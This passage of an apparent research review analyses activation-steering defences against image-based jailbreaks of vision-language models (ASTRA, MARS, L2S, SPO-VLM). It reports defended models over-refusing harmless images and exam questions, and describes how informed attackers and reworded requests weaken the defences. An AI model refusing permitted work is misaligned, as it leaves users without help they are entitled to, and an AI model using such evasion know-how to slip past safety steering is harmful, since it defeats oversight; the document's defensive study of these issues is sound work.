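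MMBench tests about twenty visual skills with multiple-choice questions. The researchers used 200 of its questions and 100 from MM-Vet, so changes of a point or two mean little. In their retest, Zeng and colleagues found a more consistent decline on MM-Vet, from 28.1 to 25.3 for LLaVA-1.5, from 23.3 to 19.7 for MiniGPT-4, and from 52.6 to 50.1 for Qwen2.5-VL.

They also measured slower responses, with LLaVA-1.5 taking 2.52 seconds per answer on MM-Vet instead of 1.71. The per-token figures could still hold if the answers were longer.

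The XSTest result does not measure over-refusal on images. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for text models, and each of its 250 harmless prompts is a single English sentence, such as a question about how to build a weapon in Minecraft. Wang and colleagues' description of their test mentions no images, so they appear to have used text alone. A model with ASTRA could pass this test and still refuse harmless questions about images, such as which knife in a photograph is best for bread.

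Wang and colleagues' scoring is also a problem because it detects refusals by searching for fixed phrases. Röttger and colleagues labelled replies by hand because refusals take many forms. Under phrase matching, an evasive answer to a harmless request would count as compliance if it contained none of the phrases. The same answer to a harmful request would count as safe, so evasiveness could improve ASTRA's scores on both tests.

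### Attackers who know the defence

In all the results so far, the attacker made the image without knowing about ASTRA. Wang and colleagues also tested an informed attacker, who has the model's weights, the steering vector, the centre $x_0$ and the strength $\alpha$. This attacker makes 30 new adversarial images against the defended model. The figures are again averages over the four perturbation strengths.

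| Model and measure | No defence | ASTRA, unaware attacker | ASTRA, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, ASR | 48.6% | 11.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, ASR | 71.5% | 11.2% | 61.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, ASR | 54.3% | 10.4% | 32.5% |
| MiniGPT-4, toxicity | 48.8% | 7.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2-VL, toxicity | 52.8% | 5.9% | 17.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, toxicity | 84.8% | 34.8% | 65.1% |

The paper concludes that ASTRA still gives robust protection in most cases. That is fair for MiniGPT-4, but on Qwen2-VL the informed attacker's ASR was 58–69%, only 7 to 13 points below the undefended model. On LLaVA-1.5, ASTRA lost about half of its protective effect. Qwen2-VL kept most of its gain on toxicity, which shows that robustness on one kind of harm doesn't guarantee robustness on another.

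The design of ASTRA's steering rule may help explain why the method fails on Qwen2-VL. ASTRA does nothing when the re-centred activation has no positive component along $v$, so it won't steer the model if an image elicits a harmful answer through a different internal mechanism. A single vector at a single layer covers only the mechanisms that the 16 original images used.

Later studies haven't settled how common this weakness is. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* repeats the test for NullSteer and shows results for MiniGPT-4. At the limit of 64/255, ASR was 49.1% without a defence, 24.6% with ASTRA and 19.3% with NullSteer. ASTRA was also most robust on MiniGPT-4, so these results don't show whether NullSteer would be robust on Qwen2-VL. Wei and colleagues tested JRS-Rem against a more restricted attacker.

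An attacker may not need inside knowledge. In *STEERPROBE*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that reformulating harmful requests raised the average rate of harmful answers under three other steering defences from 7.43% to 18.36%.

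## MARS: applying a refusal direction learned from text to images

D'Incà and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a refusal direction learned from text works on images. In June 2026 they published Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), a defence built on such a direction. MARS derives the direction from text prompts and needs no harmful images. The only images used to prepare the defence are randomly coloured ones with no recognisable content.

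MARS uses a refusal direction computed from text alone, first to decide whether to steer and then to cause the refusal. It therefore needs the direction to transfer to images in two ways. Adding the direction must still make the model refuse when the prompt includes a picture, which would be unsurprising because the same backbone writes the reply. The direction must also distinguish harmful images from harmless ones, which is less obvious because no images were used to compute it.

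### Amplifying what is already there

The researchers gave each model 100 harmful prompts from MaliciousInstruct and 100 everyday requests from Alpaca, all as text. They kept the harmful prompts that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, then computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last prompt token in every layer. As in the study by Arditi and colleagues, this contrast mixes harmfulness with refusal.

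They then asked three models to caption images from ViSU, a set of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. While the model ran, they amplified the component of the activation along the unit refusal direction $\hat r$:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(\hat r^{\top} x)\,\hat r.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this doubles the component, so each activation moves further in the direction it already leans, whether towards refusal or away from it. If activations for harmful images lean towards refusal and those for harmless images don't, this rule will separate them without a classifier.

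At $\alpha = 1$, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones at the vast majority of layers. Refusal of unsafe images peaked at layer 31 in Gemma 3 4B, layer 16 in Qwen3-VL 8B and layer 19 in InternVL3.5 8B. So the text direction carries some information about which images are harmful. But at many layers the models also refused safe images, and Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them at layer 10.

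Steering more strongly didn't solve the problem. The researchers raised the steering strength $\alpha$ to as much as 3 at the layer with the widest gap between safe and unsafe images. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 refused more unsafe images but also more safe ones, and accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell. Gemma 3 became less safe at a strength of only 2.

### Re-centring with coloured images

In Gemma 3, safe and unsafe images both had activations with a large positive component along the refusal direction, so the rule pushed both towards refusal. To measure how well the direction distinguishes the two, D'Incà and colleagues defined a separation score. It is the average cosine with $\hat r$ over unsafe images minus the average over safe ones:

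$$\text{Sep} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{unsafe}} \cos(x, \hat r) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{safe}} \cos(x, \hat r).$$

The score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in the other two models. The researchers suspected that any picture adds a large common component to the activations, which points partly towards refusal and hides the smaller effect of the picture's content. They estimated this component by averaging the activations for 128 randomly coloured images, and subtracted the average, $\mu_{\text{neutral}}$, from every activation before measuring it.

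Suppose that $\hat r = (1,0)$ and the neutral average is $(3,5)$. A safe image is at $(2.5,5.2)$ and an unsafe one at $(4,5)$. Their components along $\hat r$ are 2.5 and 4, both positive, so amplification pushes both towards refusal. Re-centring gives

$$(2.5,5.2) - (3,5) = (-0.5,0.2), \qquad (4,5) - (3,5) = (1,0).$$

Now only the unsafe image has a positive component.

After re-centring, the separation score rose across layers in all three models. Part of this rise occurs because the re-centred vectors are much shorter, which spreads out their cosines. In the example, the score rises from about 0.19 to 1.93, but the two components stay 1.5 apart because the same vector is subtracted from both. Re-centring therefore supplies a sensible zero point without any labelled images, but it doesn't make the direction better at ranking images by harm.

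Finding the zero point also takes few images. Using 8 coloured images instead of 128 changed the refusal rate for unsafe images by less than one percentage point on four of the five models in the main tests. On the fifth, Molmo2, the rate fell from 68.1% to 63.7%.

### A gate that is nearly all or nothing

MARS replaces plain amplification with a one-sided rule. It takes the re-centred component along $\hat r$ and sets negative values to zero:

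$$x_c = x - \mu_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad p = \max(\hat r^{\top} x_c,\, 0).$$

An image that leans away from refusal, compared with a coloured square, gets $p = 0$ and no steering. For the others, the strength depends on the distance $\rho$ from $x_c$ to the nearer of two text averages, one for the prompts the model answered and one for those it refused, both also centred:

$$\rho = \min\big(\lVert x_c - \mu_{\text{answered}}\rVert,\ \lVert x_c - \mu_{\text{refused}}\rVert\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\rho}{p + \varepsilon}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha\, p\, \hat r.$$

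Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The length of the step is therefore

$$\alpha p = \rho\,\frac{p}{p + \varepsilon} \approx \rho$$

for any $p$ much larger than $\varepsilon$. The component $p$ cancels out. It determines whether MARS steers but has almost no effect on how far, so the gate is close to all-or-nothing. ASTRA's rule, by contrast, steers more as the cosine grows.

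In the example, let the centred text averages be $(-2,0)$ for answered prompts and $(2,0)$ for refused ones. The unsafe image, which is at $(1,0)$ after centring, is 1 unit from the nearer average, so MARS moves it from $(4,5)$ to $(5,5)$. A borderline image at $(3.1,5)$ has a component of only 0.1 but is 1.9 units from the nearer average, so MARS moves it 1.9 units, also to $(5,5)$, a larger step despite the weaker evidence of harm.

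The researchers call the sphere of radius $\rho$ around the activation a trust region because it reaches only as far as the nearest text average. But MARS moves the activation along $\hat r$, which may not lead to that average. An image unlike the text prompts can get a large push for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, a harmless but unusual image at $(3.1,8)$ is about 3.6 units from the nearer average, mostly because of its second coordinate. MARS therefore pushes it to about $(6.7,8)$, well past the refused prompts on the first coordinate.

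MARS steers at one layer, across the whole prompt and at the first generated token. It doesn't steer later tokens because the first one largely determines whether the model refuses. MARS needs no caption or extra pass through the model.

### Choosing the layer from text alone

The best layer differs between models, and finding it by trial and error would require harmful images. MARS instead scores each layer on 100 further harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 further requests from Alpaca:

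- Direction consistency is the cosine between the original refusal direction and one computed from the new prompts.
- Separability is the share of new prompts whose activations lie closer to the correct average, computed for each kind of prompt and then averaged.
- The safe margin measures how far the new harmless prompts lie on the safe side of the midpoint between the two averages: $b - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{safe}}(\hat r^{\top} x)$, where $b = \tfrac12(\mu_{\text{answered}} + \mu_{\text{refused}})^{\top}\hat r$.

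MARS rescales each of the three scores to run from 0 to 1 across the layers, adds them and picks the layer with the highest total. The printed formula for separability counts a harmful prompt as correct when it is closer to the *safe* average, so a reimplementation should follow the written description instead.

MARS chose layer 26 in Gemma 3, layer 22 in Molmo2 and Qwen3.5, layer 23 in Qwen3-VL and layer 25 in InternVL3.5. On the two Qwen models, dropping any one score did not change the layer. On InternVL3.5, dropping the consistency score led the method to pick a layer where the model refused more unsafe images (96.3% instead of 70.4%) but also more safe ones (21.5% instead of 10.3%). On Molmo2, dropping the separability score cut refusal of unsafe images from 68.1% to 12.3%.

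### Refusal on images and video

The table shows each model without and with MARS. The first four result columns give refusal rates, and the MMMU column gives accuracy. The figures come from the paper's tables because its text attributes some of the HADES results to the wrong models.

| Model | ViSU, safe images | ViSU, unsafe images | HADES | Video-SafetyBench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | 17.9% → 59.2% | – | 39.8 → 39.8 |
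| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 17.2% → 95.8% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 16.7% → 88.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 62.0% → 98.3% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 65.3% → 99.5% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Without steering, Molmo2 refused almost none of the unsafe images in ViSU, so its behaviour didn't show that it distinguished them from safe ones. But its activations for the two differed enough that the gate made it refuse about two thirds of the unsafe images and only 7.3% of the safe ones. This fits the hypothesis behind JRS-Rem that a model can detect harm without refusing. However, the direction could instead be responding to blood or nudity, without any judgement that captioning the image would be harmful.

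For HADES, the researchers replaced the harmful instructions with a neutral request to explain the activity named in the image. This made the harm implicit, although the images still contained text. With the original wording, the undefended models already refused between 76.6% and 96.5% of requests, so a defense had less room to improve them.

On MM-SafetyBench, MARS's gains ranged from 8.8 percentage points on Gemma 3 (23.7% to 32.5%) to 41.5 on Molmo2 (39.8% to 81.3%). AdaSteer, an earlier method that takes its directions from text and adjusts their strength for each input, did slightly better than MARS on Qwen3.5 (80.0% against 76.9%). But AdaSteer hardly helped any model on unsafe ViSU images, and Molmo2 stayed at 0.2%.

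Video is a harder test of transfer because the defence used no video. The refusal rate roughly tripled on both Qwen models. On InternVL3.5 it more than doubled but reached only 11.9%, while SASA, a defence with a classifier trained on harmful multimodal data, reached 76.9%. The test included no harmless videos, so the gains may include over-refusal.

MARS can evidently find a usable refusal direction even in a model that often fails to refuse harmful prompts. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful prompts when they were presented as text, but a direction computed from those 33 raised refusal by 32.1 percentage points on HADES and 28.1 points on unsafe ViSU images. The model still accepted safe ViSU images.

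### Harmless inputs and the way refusals are counted

With MARS, InternVL3.5 improved but also refused to caption 10.3% of safe ViSU images, which would be a serious defect in a product. With SASA, it refused 4.9% of them, although Gemma 3 refused 71.1%.

Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of safe ViSU images, but its accuracy fell from 50.8 to 38.2 on MMMU and from 35.6 to 24.5 on MMMU-Pro. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal, but if refusals explain the whole fall on MMMU, the model refused about a quarter of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. One possible cause is that a coloured image is a poor zero point for a prompt with a long exam question and a diagram. The all-or-nothing gate would then make the problem worse, because even a small error in the zero point can trigger a full-sized step.

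The scores on the other four models barely changed, so the gate either rarely activated on harmless exam questions or rarely changed the answer when it did. Testing only on harmless photographs would not have revealed the failure on Qwen3.5.

The refusal rates are measured by matching phrases such as "I can't" and "I'm unable to", so they don't show why a model declined. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, separate refusals on safety grounds from those where the image doesn't contain the answer and those that give no clear reason. They also record replies that use refusal phrases but then attempt an answer. MARS's phrase list would count all of these as refusals.

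InternVL3.5 may have given such mixed replies. With MARS, 88.3% of its HADES replies contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard classified only 79.8% as safe, so at least 8.5% contained a refusal phrase and were still classified as unsafe. Some of these may be classifier errors, because Llama Guard couldn't see the images and was given the original harmful prompt instead. On the other four models, the safety score was higher than the refusal rate.

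### Removing parts of the method

Removing the re-centring step had very different effects across models. The table gives refusal rates on ViSU.

| Model | Safe, full MARS | Safe, no re-centring | Unsafe, full MARS | Unsafe, no re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.3% | 4.0% | 43.3% | 26.4% |
| Molmo2 | 7.3% | 99.2% | 68.1% | 97.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.3% | 63.9% | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.2% | 14.8% | 78.5% | 97.9% |
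| Qwen3.5 | 0.6% | 5.3% | 51.1% | 66.4% |

Without re-centring, the gate classified nearly every image as harmful on Molmo2. On Qwen3-VL, it still separated safe from unsafe images well, and it caught more of the unsafe ones than it did with re-centring. Gemma 3 refused fewer unsafe images, and its MMMU-Pro score fell from 26.6 to 17.2, so the steering seems to have disrupted the model without producing refusals.

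Removing the one-sided gate hardly changed refusal on any model, as the formula predicts. Without the gate, the method pushes images with a negative component away from refusal, but the models were already answering most of those. The gate protects ordinary performance a little, since MMMU-Pro scores fell by 0.5 to 2.2 points without it.

Steering every layer at once worked much worse than steering one. Gemma 3 and Molmo2 each refused less than 1% of unsafe images, which for Gemma 3 was lower than with no defence. InternVL3.5's MMMU-Pro score fell from 36.5 to 18.0.

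### Other evidence that text directions transfer

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* compared a refusal direction with random directions of equal size on five models, at three layers each. D'Incà and colleagues didn't make this comparison. Steering with the refusal direction, computed from refused and answered text prompts, raised refusal of jailbreaks with images by an average of 17 percentage points, while random directions lowered it by 1 point. On FigStep, refusal rose from 40.9% to 56.1% with the refusal direction and stayed at 40.9% with random ones.

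The effect again depended heavily on the layer. In Pixtral-12B, the text direction raised the refusal rate from 18.8% to 77.1% at layer 20 but only from 26.2% to 29.2% at layer 10. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it had no effect at layer 16. The audit reports almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, but the scores for this direction are identical to those for another direction in all 30 comparisons. That looks like a copying error, so it remains unclear how much the direction reduces accuracy.

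Directions for concepts other than refusal also transfer from text to images. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took vectors for spatial relations and counting from text-only backbones and added them to the corresponding VLMs. Accuracy rose by up to 7.3 percentage points on spatial questions and by up to 3.3 on counting. Adding a text vector for "red" made a model describe a yellow-orange image as red. The backbone's directions for ordinary concepts therefore keep some of their meaning after it learns to process images.

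### Why ASTRA's authors found text vectors poor

Wang and colleagues objected that refusal vectors from text, which they appear to have added at a fixed strength, make a model refuse regardless of the input. MARS had a similar effect on Molmo2 without re-centring, making the model refuse 99.2% of safe images. With re-centring, the same direction made it refuse 7.3%. The over-refusal came from how the direction was applied, not from its origin in text.

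AdaSteer adapts its strength to the input but still had little effect on ViSU, so the zero point and the choice of layer probably matter too. Wang and colleagues set the layer by model size, whereas MARS chose a layer for each model.

Both studies tested vectors learned from text on LLaVA-1.5-13B. The fixed refusal vector more than halved the attack success rate (ASR) on adversarial images, and MARS made the model refuse more harmful images.

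The kind of attack is a larger difference, and it leaves the conflict unresolved. ASTRA's jailbreak test paired an openly harmful request with an image containing a perturbation optimised to make the model comply. In the MARS tests, the wording was neutral and the image itself showed or named something harmful. A harmful picture may produce a signal along the refusal direction that the gate can detect, but an optimised perturbation could remove that signal, because the attacker wants to avoid triggering a refusal.

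MARS's gate has the same weakness as ASTRA's, because it does nothing if the re-centred component falls below zero, whereas a fixed refusal vector is applied regardless. D'Incà and colleagues didn't test MARS against optimised images or an attacker who knows about the defence, so their results don't refute ASTRA's case for taking vectors from adversarial images.

### Do images push towards "safe" or towards refusal?

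Zou and colleagues found that images shift harmful requests towards "safe", while D'Incà and colleagues found that images lean towards refusal. The two studies use different reference points. ShiftDC measures movement by comparing a request with an image to the same request with a caption in place of the image. The raw cosine in the MARS study measures position relative to the origin, which has no particular meaning for safety.

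The two findings can hold for the same input. The unsafe image in the example was at $(4,5)$, which has a positive component along the refusal direction. Suppose that the same request with a caption is at $(6,1)$. Replacing the caption with the image then shifts the activation by

$$(4,5) - (6,1) = (-2,4).$$

The image has moved the request 2 units *away* from refusal, even though its activation still points towards refusal when measured from the origin.

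The prompts also differed. ShiftDC's harmful inputs included questions from MM-SafetyBench, such as how to make the product in the picture. ViSU images came with a request for a caption, which a model may treat as a routine task whatever the image shows. The activation at the last prompt token reflects both the task and the image, so the two sets of activations could differ even within the same model.

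ShiftDC's analysis used LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, both from 2023, whereas the MARS analysis used the newer Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. The lean towards refusal also varied among the newer models. It was strongest in Gemma 3. Without re-centring, the gate made Molmo2 refuse almost every safe image, but Qwen3-VL only 14.8% of them.

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* measured how adding a harmless image to harmful requests shifts a model's activations. The shift had a positive cosine with the text-derived direction at all 15 combinations of model and layer, averaging 0.35. The researchers interpret this as movement from refusal to compliance. They don't state which way their direction points, but subtracting it restored refusals, which supports their interpretation.

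This favours ShiftDC's account of the movement, but the audit used only requests that the models refused as text, which makes a move towards compliance more likely to appear. It also included none of the three models whose activations the MARS study analysed. Measuring the shift from caption to image in Gemma 3 would be a more direct test. Until then, Gemma 3's lean towards refusal is weak grounds for expecting ShiftDC to make the model less safe, because ShiftDC corrects the movement rather than the position.

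## L2S: predicting a steering vector for each input

MARS decides for each input whether to steer, but it always steers towards refusal. That suits a request for bomb instructions, but someone who asks how to pay less tax should instead get general information and a recommendation to see a financial adviser. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence called Learn-to-Steer (L2S), in which a small network predicts a separate steering vector for each input. They released the paper in August 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS that year.

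### Why one vector can't produce two kinds of reply

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation controls refusal and the second controls whether the model recommends an expert, and that each behaviour appears when its coordinate is above 2. A harmful request and a health question both start at 0 on both coordinates. The harmful request needs the vector $(4,0)$ and the health question needs $(0,4)$. If three quarters of the training examples are harmful, the average vector is

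$$0.75\,(4,0) + 0.25\,(0,4) = (3,1).$$

This vector makes the model refuse both requests. At half strength, $(1.5,0.5)$, it produces neither a refusal nor a recommendation to see a doctor. At triple strength, $(9,3)$, it pushes the model to recommend a doctor but pushes it much harder to refuse. ASTRA adapts only the strength, so it can't help with the health question, which needs a different direction.

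The right reply depends partly on policy. Parekh and colleagues describe their preference for referral over refusal as a subjective opinion about how a model should behave, and a developer using L2S can choose a different behavior.

### Building the target vectors

The network learns from examples of good steering vectors, produced by a procedure called Prompt-to-Steer (P2S). P2S takes a training request with its image and appends two alternative continuations, as if the model had already written them. For a harmful request, one continuation treats the request as harmful and the other treats it as safe. For a legal, financial or health question, the desired continuation says that a human expert is better placed to answer than an AI.

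The target is the difference between the activations at the last token of each continuation, at layer 15:

$$z = x_{\text{desired}} - x_{\text{undesired}}.$$

Both versions contain the same image and request, so the subtraction cancels much of what they share, but not all of it. Even when every request used the same pair of continuations, the vectors clustered loosely by topic.

P2S can steer a model directly by adding $\alpha z$, but this requires knowing in advance which continuations fit the request. Parekh and colleagues therefore treat it as an ideal case and compare L2S with it.

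### What the network learns

The L2S network $g$ has two layers. It compresses an activation of 4,096 numbers to 100 and expands the result to a steering vector of 4,096, which takes about 820,000 weights. In the main safety experiment, it reads the activation $c$ at the last token of the prompt, at layer 30. Training minimises the squared distance to the target:

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - g(c) \rVert^2.$$

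The researchers also added terms for absolute error and cosine similarity, which helped slightly.

The prediction that minimises squared error is the average target over inputs the network can't distinguish. In the example, a network that can distinguish a health question from a harmful request should predict $(0,4)$ for the health question, while one that can't should predict $(3,1)$, the same as the fixed average. L2S can therefore beat an average vector only if the activation indicates which kind of reply the request needs.

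During generation, L2S adds the prediction at layer 15 to the activation of every token the model writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, g(c).$$

The network can read a later layer than the one it steers, without an extra forward pass, because the model has already processed the prompt when steering begins. But this formula doesn't steer the first token of the reply, because the model chooses that token from the last prompt activation, which the formula leaves unchanged. D'Incà and colleagues argue that the first token largely determines whether a model refuses. This may be why the sample replies under L2S often describe the picture before calling the activity dangerous.

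To choose the steering layer, the researchers tried P2S at 11 layers on 200 training requests and counted replies with words such as "harmful" or "dangerous". Training the network took 10 to 20 seconds on one GPU, because it uses stored activations and doesn't need to run the VLM.

### Harmful answers and referrals

Parekh and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,531 requests from MM-SafetyBench, using images that combine a generated picture with written words. The model was supposed to avoid helping in nine of the 12 scenarios and to give a referral in the other three (legal, financial and health advice). They used a random 80% of the requests for training and the rest for testing.

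Llama Guard 3 gave each answer a probability of being unsafe. The unsafe score is the share of answers whose probability is above a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 upwards. The referral rate is the share of answers to legal, financial and health questions that contain a phrase such as "consult a". Gemini 2.0 Flash rated answer quality from 0 to 9.

| Steering | LLaVA: unsafe | LLaVA: referral | LLaVA: quality | Qwen2-VL: unsafe | Qwen2-VL: referral | Qwen2-VL: quality |
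|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 25.0% | 6.92 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 7.23 |
| Safety prompt, no steering | 24.8% | 19.7% | 7.34 | 7.3% | 28.9% | 5.68 |
| Random vector | 18.3% | 22.4% | 6.36 | 20.4% | 1.3% | 7.91 |
| Average of all targets | 16.1% | 32.9% | 6.61 | 9.3% | 40.8% | 7.61 |
| Average, harm continuations only | 8.9% | 27.6% | 6.42 | 4.6% | 31.6% | 7.62 |
| L2S | 8.2% | 39.5% | 6.56 | 5.8% | 59.2% | 7.78 |
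| P2S (ideal case) | 9.4% | 38.2% | 6.49 | 4.7% | 56.5% | 7.95 |

The average vector built from mixed targets gave more referrals but also more unsafe answers than the one built only from harm continuations. L2S largely avoided this trade-off, which is the same conflict as in the example.

L2S has an advantage in referrals, but not in preventing harm. On Qwen2-VL, the harm-only average had a lower unsafe score than L2S, although the paper says that L2S outperforms every baseline on every behaviour. On LLaVA, the difference between the two was not statistically significant ($p = 0.75$). A single fixed vector was enough to stop harmful answers on this benchmark.

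A random vector of the same length reduced the unsafe score on LLaVA almost half as much as L2S did. Part of the effect of steering may therefore come from disrupting the model in general.

The referral rates are consistent with a test set of 76 questions, so L2S leads the average of all targets by 5 answers on LLaVA and 14 on Qwen2-VL. The phrase list is also loose, because it includes "medical care" and "provide guidance", which can appear in an answer that doesn't refer anyone to an expert.

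Gemini was told to score whether an answer is coherent and on topic, and to ignore whether it gives specific steps, so the quality score can miss a loss of usefulness. For example, the researchers noticed that the harm-only average often made LLaVA treat ordinary financial questions as dangerous, yet its quality score was only 0.14 points below L2S's. L2S also had failures, such as a reply about insurance fraud that discussed how to avoid getting caught before advising against fraud.

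### The gap between prediction and ideal

L2S did about as well as P2S, although P2S was given the kind of reply each request needed. L2S's unsafe score was slightly lower on LLaVA (8.2% against 9.4%, not a significant difference) and slightly higher on Qwen2-VL (5.8% against 4.7%). L2S also produced one more referral than P2S on LLaVA and two more on Qwen2-VL.

The prediction task was probably easy, because target vectors were very similar within each kind of reply but not across kinds. The network therefore mostly had to recognise which kind of reply a request needed. A classifier that picks one of a few stored vectors might do as well, but the study has no such baseline.

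The network may not have needed the image. In examples from Parekh and colleagues' conference slides, the text paired with a harmful image asks for steps to perform the activity "without detection", while the text paired with a financial image asks for advice "based on individual financial plans". This wording is enough to identify the right kind of reply. Swapping the texts between images would show whether L2S responds to the image's content.

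The method also works outside safety. On POPE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, L2S raised LLaVA's accuracy on the easiest subset from 82.7% to 86.5%.

### Learning when not to steer

In a second safety experiment, the network learned not to steer LLaVA's responses to safe requests. Parekh and colleagues trained a new version on VLGuard, which contains both safe and unsafe requests, and set the target steering vector for every safe request to zero. They also replaced the network's hidden units with a type that can output exactly zero.

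With L2S, 87.4% of answers to safe requests stayed identical to the undefended model's, compared with 5.2% for the average vector. Gemini rated the L2S answer better than the average vector's in 71.8% of comparisons on these requests. The experiment provides less evidence about safety because the undefended model's unsafe score was only 3.0%. Both methods reduced it to about 1.4%.

The network has in effect learned whether to steer as well as which vector to use. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) point out in *Where to Steer* that steering with a fixed vector only when an input meets some condition is a special case of L2S.

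### SPO-VLM: training the vector itself

A month after L2S, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed SPO-VLM in *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization*. It trains a single vector for a chosen layer and uses it for every input, whereas L2S trains a network to produce a different vector for each one. SPO-VLM can therefore suppress harmful answers but can't choose between refusal and referral.

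Stage I computes a difference in means from each of three datasets and adds them with fixed weights:

$$v = 0.5\,v_1 + 0.4\,v_2 + 0.4\,v_3.$$

The datasets are RealToxicityPrompts, AdvBench (a set of harmful instructions) and a set of harmful prompts from Anthropic. The vector acts at the same layers as ASTRA's.

Stage II adjusts $v$ by reinforcement learning and keeps the model's weights frozen. Each training example has a text prompt, an image, a preferred response $r_T$ and an undesired response $r_O$. The method compares how much the vector changes the probability of each whole response:

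$$q = \frac{\pi(r_T \mid x+v)}{\pi(r_T \mid x)} - \frac{\pi(r_O \mid x+v)}{\pi(r_O \mid x)}.$$

A positive $q$ means that the vector favours the preferred response. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(qA,\ \operatorname{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big],$$

where $A$ is the reward minus the reward that a small second network expected. The clipping comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can go.

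The reward has one part for low toxicity and one for consistency between the image and its caption:

$$R = 2\big(e^{-\beta\,\text{toxicity}} - 0.5\big) - \cos(\bar I, \bar C).$$

Here $\bar I$ and $\bar C$ are the average activations of the image tokens and the caption tokens. The minus sign before the cosine is probably a misprint, because it rewards a mismatch between image and caption, the opposite of the stated aim.

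The clipping also looks wrong. Ordinary PPO clips a single ratio to a range around 1, which is the ratio's value when the policy has not changed. Here $q$ is a difference between two ratios and equals 0 when the vector has no effect, but the printed formula still clips it around 1. As a result, an example with a negative $A$ contributes nothing to the update whenever $q$ is below $1-\epsilon$. Anyone reimplementing the method would need the code to know what the researchers ran.

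### Results for SPO-VLM

Wu and colleagues compared SPO-VLM with ASTRA on three models. The AdvBench and Anthropic columns give attack success rates.

| Model and defence | Toxicity | AdvBench | Anthropic prompts | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B, none | 38.2% | 19.2% | 73.5% | 32.6 | 1,742 |
| ASTRA | 10.2% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 17.7 | 1,086 |
| SPO-VLM | 9.3% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 31.1 | 1,370 |
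| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 30.7% | 75.0% | 55.2% | 49.1 | 1,630 |
| ASTRA | 14.2% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 48.7 | 685 |
| SPO-VLM | 11.5% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 49.8 | 1,753 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 85.7% | 36.8% | 74.0% | 28.6 | 1,560 |
| ASTRA | 81.4% | 5.8% | 24.1% | 14.9 | 1,320 |
| SPO-VLM | 50.4% | 4.4% | 12.2% | 20.2 | 1,489 |

SPO-VLM was safer than ASTRA in every case, though often by only a point or two. It preserved utility on Qwen2-VL but not on the other models. LLaVA lost about 30% of its MM-Vet score, and MiniGPT-4 lost 372 points on MME.

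ASTRA's low utility scores may make SPO-VLM look better than it is. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ASTRA lowered LLaVA's MM-Vet score by only 2 points and slightly raised MiniGPT-4's, but in the SPO-VLM tests it roughly halved both. With ASTRA, Qwen2-VL also scored below the 700 points on MME that a model would earn by always answering "yes". That is hard to reconcile with its MM-Vet score, which barely changed.

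On Qwen2-VL, Stage I alone accounted for most of the gain against jailbreaks. It cut ASR on AdvBench from 75.0% to 11.0%, and Stage II lowered it to 6.4%. Reinforcement learning made more difference to toxicity, which fell from 30.7% to 21.0% after Stage I and to 11.5% after Stage II. But the reward and the test appear to use the same toxicity classifier, Detoxify, so some of this improvement could come from learning what that classifier penalises. The comparison of stages covers only safety, so it doesn't show whether the caption reward helped preserve the model's visual abilities.

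### Labels and unfamiliar inputs

L2S and SPO-VLM both need more labelled data than MARS, which uses no harmful images. L2S needs harmful requests with images and a label for the kind of reply each one requires, but nobody has to write the replies. Its main safety experiment used about 1,225 training examples. SPO-VLM needs preferred and undesired responses, and training it requires running the layers above the steering point.

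L2S can produce different safe behaviours for different requests, while SPO-VLM offers a better-tuned version of one behaviour. *HyperSteer* (2025) extends the idea behind L2S in text models. It generates vectors from a written steering prompt as well as the input, so a new behaviour doesn't need its own network.

The main L2S results come from a random split of one benchmark, so the test requests share their scenarios and image style with the training requests. The researchers trained a new network for the VLGuard experiment, so it doesn't test transfer either. Holding out a whole scenario, such as health advice, would be a harder and more useful test.

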